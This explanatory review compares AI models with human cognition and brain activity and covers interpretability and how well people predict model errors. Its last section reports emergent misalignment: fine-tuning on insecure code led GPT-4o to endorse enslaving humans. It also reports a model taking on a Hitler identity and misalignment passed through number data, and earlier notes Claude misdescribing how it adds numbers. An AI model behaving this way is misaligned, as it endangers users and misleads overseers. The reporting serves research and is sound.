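*Representational similarity analysis* compares which items two systems treat as alike. Suppose people rate how different three animals are, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model has two units, whose activity is 4 and 3 for a dolphin, 4 and 0 for a shark, and 0 and 3 for a cow. The distance between two animals in the model is the straight-line distance between their pairs of numbers:

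| Pair | People | Model | Model with second unit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and shark | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Dolphin and cow | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Shark and cow | 9 | 5 | 7.2 |

The last step is to correlate the columns. The three pairs are in the same order for people and the model, so the rank correlation is 1.

The final column shows a weakness of the method. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) points out that multiplying a unit's activity by a constant and shrinking its outgoing connections to compensate leaves the network's output unchanged. Doubling the second unit's activity in this way lowers the rank correlation to 0.5. A similarity score can therefore depend on details that don't affect the network's output.

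Three animals are also far too few. A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 108 sentences give 5,778 pairs, but these are not independent because each sentence appears in 107 of them.

### The odd one out

Much of the evidence about how people represent objects comes from a task in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. Each object provides context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but if it is wine, milk may go with the wine instead.

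An algorithm uses millions of such choices to work out a list of numbers for each object, one for each property, or *dimension*, that seems to guide the choices. To get the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds the results. Suppose tomato scores 2 on "food" and 0 on "drink", milk scores 2 and 2, and wine scores 1 and 3. Tomato and milk have a similarity of 4, tomato and wine 2, and milk and wine 8, so tomato is the odd one out. The algorithm produces dimensions without names, and people name them afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on each.

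The public human data contain 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human judgements, including "animal-related", "valuable or precious", "tubular" and "red". Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a different algorithm in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* and found 68, so the exact number depends partly on the method.

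Mahner and colleagues compared these human dimensions with those of the image classifier VGG-16. The network cannot do the task directly, so they used its activity just before the output to calculate which two of three images were most similar, and counted the third as its choice. From twenty million of these choices, they derived 70 dimensions. Many looked familiar, such as food, technology, roundness and green.

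Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning, mainly about appearance, or a mixture. Meaning clearly dominated the human dimensions, while far more of the network's were about appearance or a mixture. Four other networks showed the same pattern, and so did a check that used text instead of raters. The network's dimensions were also less consistent than their names suggest. When Mahner and colleagues changed the colour, shape or background of images, the dimensions mostly responded as expected from their names. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the properties people had seen in them.

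Language models have come closer to people in how they represent meaning. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models and extracted 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. The dimensions matched activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that the models that handle images made more human-like choices.

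Du and colleagues used the models' answers, whereas Mahner and colleagues used internal activity. A language model might answer that a lemon belongs with a lime because it was trained on text about fruit, regardless of how similar its internal activity is for the two words. The dimensions that Du and colleagues found summarise the models' choices well, but they are less direct evidence about what happens inside the models.

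*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived its representations from inside a language model, Llama 3 70B. These representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices, but less accurately than the ceiling of about 68% set by agreement between people (guessing gives 33%). The mismatches were concentrated in visual dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in ratings of about 4,400 words. Models without sensory training matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and motor features. Compared with people, language models thus seem to represent too little about appearance, while image classifiers seem to give it too much weight.

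The task used to elicit the representation also matters. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the structure of people's and GPT-3's concepts from three tasks: listing features, judging similarity within triplets and rating the similarity of pairs. People's concepts had much the same structure in all three. GPT-3's varied with the task, although the structure from its triplet judgments accounted for 80% of the variance in the human triplet data. A study that used only triplets would therefore have missed the inconsistency.

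### Predicting brain activity from a model

Researchers can also try to predict each neuron's response from the model's units, instead of comparing distances. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes how the Brain-Score benchmark does this. Monkeys view photographs while electrodes record from visual areas of their brains, and the network processes the same photographs. For each recording site, a program uses 90% of the images to find the weighted combination of model units that best matches the site's responses, then predicts the responses to the other 10%. It does this ten times, holding back different images each time.

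Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so no model can predict them perfectly. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the correlation by a measure of how repeatable the responses are. If predictions correlate with responses at 0.60 and this measure is 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.67. Squaring it gives 0.44, so the model explains 44% of the explainable variation.

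Networks with very different designs can easily get high scores on this test, so high scores are weak evidence of which design the brain resembles. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 objects. IT is the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. All nine networks did well after they were trained on images and fitted to the brain data.

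*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, 2024) found that language models given only written captions of 1,000 photographs could predict activity in the visual cortex of people looking at those photographs. The models also predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques, in a markedly similar pattern. Macaques have no language, so the result probably doesn't depend on viewers describing the photographs to themselves. Conwell's explanation is that text reflects regularities of the visible world, such as which objects occur together. A model can thus predict part of a brain's activity because both reflect the same world, even if they process it in very different ways.

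Claims about language have met a similar objection. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) recounts that a 2021 study found that transformers predicted nearly all of the predictable brain activity evoked by sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this to how the researchers had divided the data into training and test sets. Brain scans resemble those taken just before them, so a model tested on scans taken right next to its training scans can score well without capturing anything about the sentences.

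A better test is whether the fitted combination works on new kinds of material. In *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) used multilingual models and brain scans of speakers of 21 languages. Combinations fitted on some languages also predicted brain responses in languages left out of the fitting. Similarity between neighbouring scans cannot explain this result, nor can the sound or spelling of particular words. The result is good evidence that the models and the brain share some information about meaning, but not that they compute it in the same way.

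Scores also depend on what the subject is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* found that networks predicted monkeys' IT neurons better when the monkeys just looked at pictures than when they did a recognition task. The drop was largest between 170 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when signals have had time to travel back from later brain areas. The activity recorded during the task, which the networks predicted less well, was the better predictor of which images the monkeys got right.

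Researchers have not agreed on a remedy. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes allowing only the kinds of mapping needed to match one animal's brain to another's. A more flexible mapping might make a poor model look good, while matching single neurons one to one is so strict that even two animals of the same species would fail to match. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists still disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

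### Predicting a model from brain activity

Predicting neurons from a model shows whether the model contains what the neurons encode, but not what else it contains. Suppose a model has three units, which track how round, how red and how finely speckled an object is. One neuron responds to roundness plus redness, and another to roundness minus redness. The model's units predict both neurons perfectly. In the other direction, half the sum of the neurons' responses gives roundness and half the difference gives redness, but the responses can't predict the unit that tracks speckles.

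Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto developed a test called *reverse predictivity*, which measures how well neurons predict a model's units. It was published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026. An earlier conference abstract from the project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. Models predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the models' units. The units that neurons predicted best were also more useful for predicting the monkeys' behaviour, so the poorly predicted units do not simply reflect better vision that the monkeys lack.

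Sabine Muzellec, who led the work, summarises it in the notice for a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*. Larger models, and models trained harder on a single task, predicted neurons better but were harder to predict from neurons. Developers who selected models only by the usual score, which measures how well a model predicts neurons, would therefore have chosen models that neurons predict less well, without noticing. Training on several goals that matter to an animal's behaviour improved prediction in both directions.

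Model metamers, described earlier, reveal differences that people notice and a network ignores. Reverse prediction instead tests for information that a network carries and the recorded neurons do not. Unmeasured neurons could carry some of that information, because a few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of the IT cortex, while a network may have many thousands of units. The natural control is to predict one monkey's neurons from the same number of another monkey's. Muzellec uses prediction between two primate brains as the standard that a fully brain-like model should meet.

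Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a network trained on unlabelled photographs with neurons at 168 recording sites, using 3,200 images. The neurons explained only 12% of the variation in the network's units. They then retrained the network with a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer independent directions, and the neurons explained 29%.

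To combine the two scores, they use a formula that penalises imbalance:

combined score = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. If the formula holds for the averages Kostousov and colleagues report, forward prediction fell from roughly 60% to 33%, a loss they call modest. The forward and reverse scores became more balanced largely because forward prediction got worse. A reverse score can also rise only because a network has fewer independent features left to predict, so neither direction is enough on its own.

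### Who did what to whom

In most brain studies of language, sentences with different meanings also contain different words. A model could therefore match brain responses to these sentences by representing their vocabulary and ignoring their grammar. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. One was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and a variant with swapped roles was "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Both contain the same words, so a model that only averages word meanings represents them identically.

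Thirty people read each sentence four times in a brain scanner, and 502 others rated the similarity of pairs of sentences. Fodor and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to compare four kinds of model with both sets of data. Besides word averages, they tested five transformers that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers, a graph that links each participant to the action, and a hybrid that keeps a separate list for each role, such as who acts and who receives. The table shows the correlations for the 918 pairs that share most of their words:

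| | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word averages | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with separate roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked for ratings | – | 0.838 |

A negative correlation means that the sentence pairs a model treated as more alike tended to evoke less similar brain activity. The transformers did better than word averages but worse than the two models with explicit roles. In both comparisons, the transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar.

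The brain result is weaker than the ratings result. The best model's correlation with brain activity was only 0.07, and people's ratings of the sentences had a correlation close to zero. If the scans mainly reflected sentence meaning, the ratings should have matched them best. The graph model also fitted the visual cortex better than it fitted the language areas, which suggests that the appearance of the sentences had some influence. Fodor and colleagues got the same ordering of the models when they controlled for visual similarity and for sentence length, so appearance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

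The ratings are much more reliable, with a corrected split-half reliability of 0.954. They also show that transformers can identify who did what, since GPT-4 is a transformer and its stated ratings came closer to people's than any other method's. The hybrid model even relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. As Fodor and colleagues acknowledge, transformers encode sentence structure, but it has too little influence on the single list of numbers that represents the whole sentence.

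Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four language models. Swapping the roles in a sentence affected the models' overall representations much less than it affected people's judgements of similarity. But some attention heads, the components that move information between words, tracked the roles reliably. Whether a model represents who did what therefore depends on which part of the model researchers examine.

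The choice of sentences and formulas also changed the ranking of the models. On all 5,778 pairs, most of which differ in vocabulary, the transformers matched people's ratings better than the other three kinds of model. The hybrid did better than the transformers only on the 918 difficult pairs. When Fodor and colleagues compared the same kind of graph with a different similarity formula, its match with brain activity was low. A claim that a model is more or less brain-like means little unless it specifies the stimuli and the formula.

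### From what a model encodes to what it does with it

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most of the models, the ratings fitted a logarithmic scale on which the gaps between years shrink with distance from 2025, much as human perception shrinks differences between large quantities. On this scale, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart (ln 20 − ln 10), while 1525 and 1535 are only 0.02 apart. The researchers then used *probes*, which are simple formulas trained to read some property, such as the date, from a model's activity. In the Qwen models, they found plain numerical distance in early layers and distance relative to 2025 in later ones.

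The study compared the models with a law of human perception but did not ask people to rate the same years. It also fixed the reference year at 2025, though a separate estimate put it between 2010 and 2024 for the five models with a clear one. A probe shows only that information is present, and a model may encode a date without ever using it. To find the steps of a calculation, researchers have to trace the information forward to the answer and alter it along the way.

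### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal computations of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, made up of millions of *features*. Each feature becomes active for a recognisable kind of input, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then suppressed or replaced features in the original model to see whether its output changed as these calculations predicted.

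When the model had to complete "36+59=", it used two paths at once:

1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a times table, but for addition. Its result is that the sum ends in 5.
3. Later features combined the two, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

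The method works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is still the closest candidate when the estimate is off by almost five in either direction. No step in these paths corresponds to carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

The model's mistakes might not reveal this. If the estimate fell a little below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A person who adds the columns but forgets to carry also gets 85. The same wrong answer could therefore come from two different methods, which is one reason high error consistency is such weak evidence about strategy.

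Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to calculate and to explain in separate ways. Training rewarded it for predicting correct sums by whatever internal method worked, and it learned to explain sums from text in which people describe the standard procedure.

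This is strong evidence that a model can explain the arithmetic fluently and correctly while misdescribing how it got the answer. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because people also give plausible but mistaken accounts of their own thinking, and many estimate a sum before they work out its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace human addition for comparison. The finding is also limited to an answer the model produced at once. A reasoning model that writes down the carried 1 can use that digit in its next step, so its written working may be closer to the real calculation, though it may be incomplete.

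The tracing method also has large gaps. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even on short prompts it captured only a fraction of the computation. The diagrams come from the substitute model, which may work differently from the original, and they don't show why attention heads move information from one word to another. The tests on the original model are good evidence that the two addition paths exist and affect the answer, but they can't rule out a third path that the substitute missed.

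### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The addition method is unfamiliar, but anyone can follow a written description of it. It is less obvious that people could learn a concept from a system that far outperforms them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player.

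AlphaZero looks ahead from a position and compares possible continuations. Schut and colleagues recorded its network's activity along continuations it preferred and ones it rejected. They then searched for a direction in that activity, which is a weighted combination of units whose value was consistently higher for the preferred continuations in a set of positions. They treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

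Most candidate concepts were not useful for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested whether that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To check that it was new, they tested whether it fitted AlphaZero's internal activity on its own games better than its activity on human games.

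Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, without any explanation in words, and finally they tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural-looking move when a position comes from AlphaZero. The result also does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that a weaker network failed to learn.

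## Measuring whether people can predict what a model will do

Most people who rely on a model cannot trace its internal computations, so they form expectations about its behaviour from the answers they have seen. Researchers can measure how accurate these expectations are by showing people some of a model's behaviour, asking them to predict what it will do next, and scoring the predictions. A model could be very unlike people and still be easy to predict, as long as its oddities follow a pattern that people can learn.

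The score needs a baseline. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, someone who always predicts success will be correct 90% of the time without knowing anything about which questions it fails. One remedy is to ask for probabilities and average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who says 90% every time scores 0.09. One who picks out 20 doubtful questions that include 8 of the 10 failures, and says 60% for those and 97.5% for the other 80, scores about 0.07.

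### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a single answer from a language model changes people's expectations of it. Participants estimated how likely the model was to get a question right, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers call the rule connecting what people see with what they then expect the *human generalisation function*.

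They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so after each stage of the survey the team trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those pairs in the next stage.

BERT was also used to predict how people generalise. Given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that did not, it identified which was which 81% of the time. A formula based only on whether the model's answer was right scored 60%, and GPT-4 scored 64% after seeing ten examples. People therefore generalise fairly consistently. They also seem to learn more from the model's wrong answers than from its right ones, since BERT's average predicted probability that people would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and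 32% after a right one.

Such habits can make a more capable model do worse in practice. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. Someone who has seen A fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, so A will always be right. Someone who has seen B solve a multivariable calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If questions from each subject are equally common, B will be right two thirds of the time.

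Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate people's confidence in each model after one answer. The score rewards high confidence on questions that the model gets right and low confidence on those it gets wrong. The researchers varied how much the wrong answers count, to represent users who would delegate a question only if their confidence exceeded a certain threshold. The table gives the scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect:

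| Confidence needed to delegate | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

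The data suggest only that people failed to foresee many of GPT-4's errors, not that they foresaw them less well than Alpaca's. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of success on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca, a far weaker model. The team sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Someone who needed 99% confidence would also rarely delegate a question to a model they gave a 62% chance of answering it correctly.

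Some of the failures were hard to foresee. Llama 2 70B worked out a quantity in economics but got a sum in basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question about another player. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and participants saw only one answer from a model they could not identify, so the study is weak evidence of what regular users of a current model expect.

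### Whether models fail where people do

People often use difficulty to predict what someone can do. A teacher who sees a student solve hard equations does not need to check easy ones, because the student can probably solve those too. Whether this reasoning works for models depends on their difficulty alignment with people, which has two forms. A model may fail on the items that people find hard, or it may be able to judge which items those are. It could have the second form without the first, just as a mathematician who makes no mistakes on a school exam may still know where the pupils will struggle.

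*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested the first form on several families of language models. Questions that were easy for people also tended to be easy for the models. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions that users could rely on them to answer correctly. An overseer therefore could not safely skip checking answers to easy questions, even though the models made more errors on hard ones.

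Newer models have changed this on standard exams. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on questions whose difficulty for real students is known. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-5 got between 92% and 98% of each exam right. Of the third of each exam that students found easiest, at most 1.3% of questions were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. Most models therefore rarely fail together on an easy exam question. But a question that a quarter of the models failed would not show up in that count, so individual models may still fail easy questions.

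To compare difficulty for models with difficulty for students, Li and colleagues used a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The team used the models' right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question was for them, then correlated this with its difficulty for students. The rank correlations were 0.13 for medicine, 0.30 for SAT verbal, 0.31 for English reading and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

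These figures are low partly because the models made so few mistakes. For about 76% of the questions on the medical exam, at least 90% of the models answered correctly. The same was true for 70% of the third that students found hardest. Questions that nearly every model solves have almost the same estimated difficulty. The remaining differences depend mostly on which of these questions the weakest models missed, so the correlations reflect Llama 2's mistakes more than GPT-5's.

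On less familiar tasks, how hard people find an item can be a poor guide to how hard a model will find it, even for recent models. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the New York Times puzzle Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters and every word must include a particular one. They gave 58 puzzles to 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and compared the words the models missed with the success rates of 10,000 human players per puzzle. The correlation between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42.

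Some common words were exceptions. Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", but 94% to 98% of the configurations missed them. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models favour words with typical spelling patterns. The game also offers players optional hints, which may make some words look easier for people than they are. Word length was a better sign that a model would miss a word. Some small models found long words up to 71 times less often than short ones, while people found them only 1.3 times less often.

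*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It combines 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. The difficulty of the answers for human markers had no observable effect on how well the models marked them, and some of the easiest marking tasks for people were the hardest for models. However, all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions, and testing more models on those questions does not add evidence about how difficulty varies between questions.

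### Why uneven ability is hard to forecast

Researchers call a model's performance *jagged* when it does very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of information. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon, where it has the answer, and less reliable between pylons, where it has to infer the answer from nearby knowledge.

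Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but the longer gaps make up 80% of the distance across the bridge, so the average gap at a random point is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average but should refuse it based on the 6.8-metre average.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, and the average length of the gap at a random point falls to 3.4 metres. The bridge is now safe enough to cross without looking, but 80% of the crossing is still over the longer gaps. Similarly, a better model may make fewer errors without its errors becoming easier to locate.

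In the model, Gans takes the expected error in a gap to be the gap's length divided by 6. The benefit of using the AI is 1 minus the expected error divided by the error the user can tolerate, which is 6 metres in this example. Before the extra pylons are added, the expected error averages 6.8 metres, so using the AI for everything gives 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13 per task. A user who knows where the pylons are could use the AI only in the short gaps. Those cover 20% of tasks and bring a benefit of 0.67 each, for an average of 0.13 over all tasks. Being able to predict the AI makes it worth using, although its ability has not changed.

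The bridge is an argument about incentives and includes no measurements of real models. The difference between 5 and 6.8 also arises only if an evaluation counts every gap equally, whatever its length. A benchmark that sampled questions in proportion to what users ask would give 6.8.

### Whether models can judge what people find hard

To test the second form of difficulty alignment, Li and colleagues gave the models each exam question with its correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. The table shows the rank correlations with real student difficulty. The last column gives the result of averaging each model's estimates over four prompts, three of which asked it to take the role of a weak, average or strong student:

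| | Medicine | English reading | SAT verbal | SAT maths | Average | Average with four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 was the more capable model but was worse on average at judging how hard students found the questions, though it did best of all on the medical exam. The models' estimates also agreed with one another more than with the student data, and they clustered at the easy end of the scale. Noise in the student data cannot explain much of this, at least in medicine, where more than 300 students answered each question.

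Role-play hardly changed how well the models answered. GPT-5 got 93.9% of the medical questions right when asked to answer as a weak student, compared with 94.6% normally. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that averaging over roles helped because random errors cancelled out, not because the models imitated students well. Averaging brought GPT-5 close to GPT-4.1, so noise in GPT-5's estimates may account for some of the gap between them in the single-prompt results.

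A model's internal activity can contain much better information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes, the simple formulas described earlier, on activity from 60 models. The probes used the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its answer, to predict how hard people had found each problem. On problems not used to train the probes, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for programming contests.

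The third set consisted of school mathematics problems, with difficulty labels based on other language models' success rates, and the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for models. That is possible, but this set differed from the others in its problems as well as in the source of its labels. A fairer test would use both kinds of label on the same problems.

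The probe results are compatible with GPT-5's 0.34. Each probe learned from 400 problems labelled with human difficulty, while Li and colleagues gave their models no examples. From the labels, a probe can learn how strongly features such as a problem's topic or number of steps predict human failure. A model asked for a rating has to estimate this without labels, and its training may have done little to reward accurate estimates of student difficulty. The two studies also used different models and exams. Researchers could test how much the lack of examples matters by giving a model 400 labelled questions and then comparing its ratings with a probe's on the same new questions.

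An overseer who wants to know where a model will fail needs forecasts of the model's errors, which even a perfect estimate of how hard questions are for humans would not provide. If most of the questions that students find hardest are easy for models, sending those questions to a human checker would waste most of the checker's time.

Li and colleagues argue that models are also bad at predicting their own mistakes. On average, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right only 56% of the time, though GPT-5 did so 67% of the time. But Li and colleagues had asked the models how hard *students* would find the questions and had given them the answers, so the ratings are a poor test of this ability. In the study by Shi and colleagues, stated confidence predicted Sonnet's errors somewhat better.

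Models' confidence is much less useful on some harder tasks. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Both also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the ratings to choose which of the experts' predictions to act on, but not which of the models'.

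### Teaching people a model's errors

Telling people where a model fails, when they cannot guess it themselves, may not help them use the model. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of the kinds of exam question on which GPT-3.5 did well or badly. The people then answered questions with the model's help, and the training did not make them more accurate.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the accuracy of the person and model as a team was the wrong measure. A person may know that the model will fail on a question but be unable to answer it either. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person who at first accepts every answer learns to reject 30, of which 18 are wrong. The person now correctly forecasts whether the model is right on 76 questions instead of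 70. But if the person can answer only 12 of the 30 rejected questions, the team still gets 70 right, made up of those 12 and the 58 correct answers the person accepted.

Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same descriptions, but asked 20 people before and after the lesson whether they would use the AI on each question. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (p = 0.0009), which is large by the usual conventions.

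This is encouraging but limited evidence. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because online workers recruited earlier had given too many careless or confused answers. Participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and no comparison group repeated them without it. The lesson also misled people on some subjects. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions where those descriptions did not fit.

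Better models may also have fewer weaknesses that people can be taught to expect. The team sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a person who learned about that weakness would still fail to anticipate nearly nine tenths of the model's errors.

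### When training produces a surprise

Developers also need to predict how further training will change a model. *Fine-tuning* is additional training of a finished model, usually on fewer, more specialised examples. People would naturally expect a model fine-tuned on one task to change mainly on that task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The model learned to do this more than 80% of the time. It also began to behave differently in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

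On one set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The team chose the questions to bring out the effect, so these figures don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly misaligned. The effect also failed to appear when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for instance for a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi,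 when OpenAI repeated the work, a model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

Few people seem to have expected this. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. His team had also run what he called "a little survey", asking people to predict the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. A small survey is limited evidence, but better than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected the result. A stronger test would collect probabilities in advance for both the main experiment and the comparisons, since someone who expected every kind of fine-tuning to cause harm would get the main result right for the wrong reason.

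Knowing about the effect does not make the next case easy to spot. In another experiment that Qureshi describes, the team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through lists of numbers, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A person checking either dataset for harmful content would have found none.

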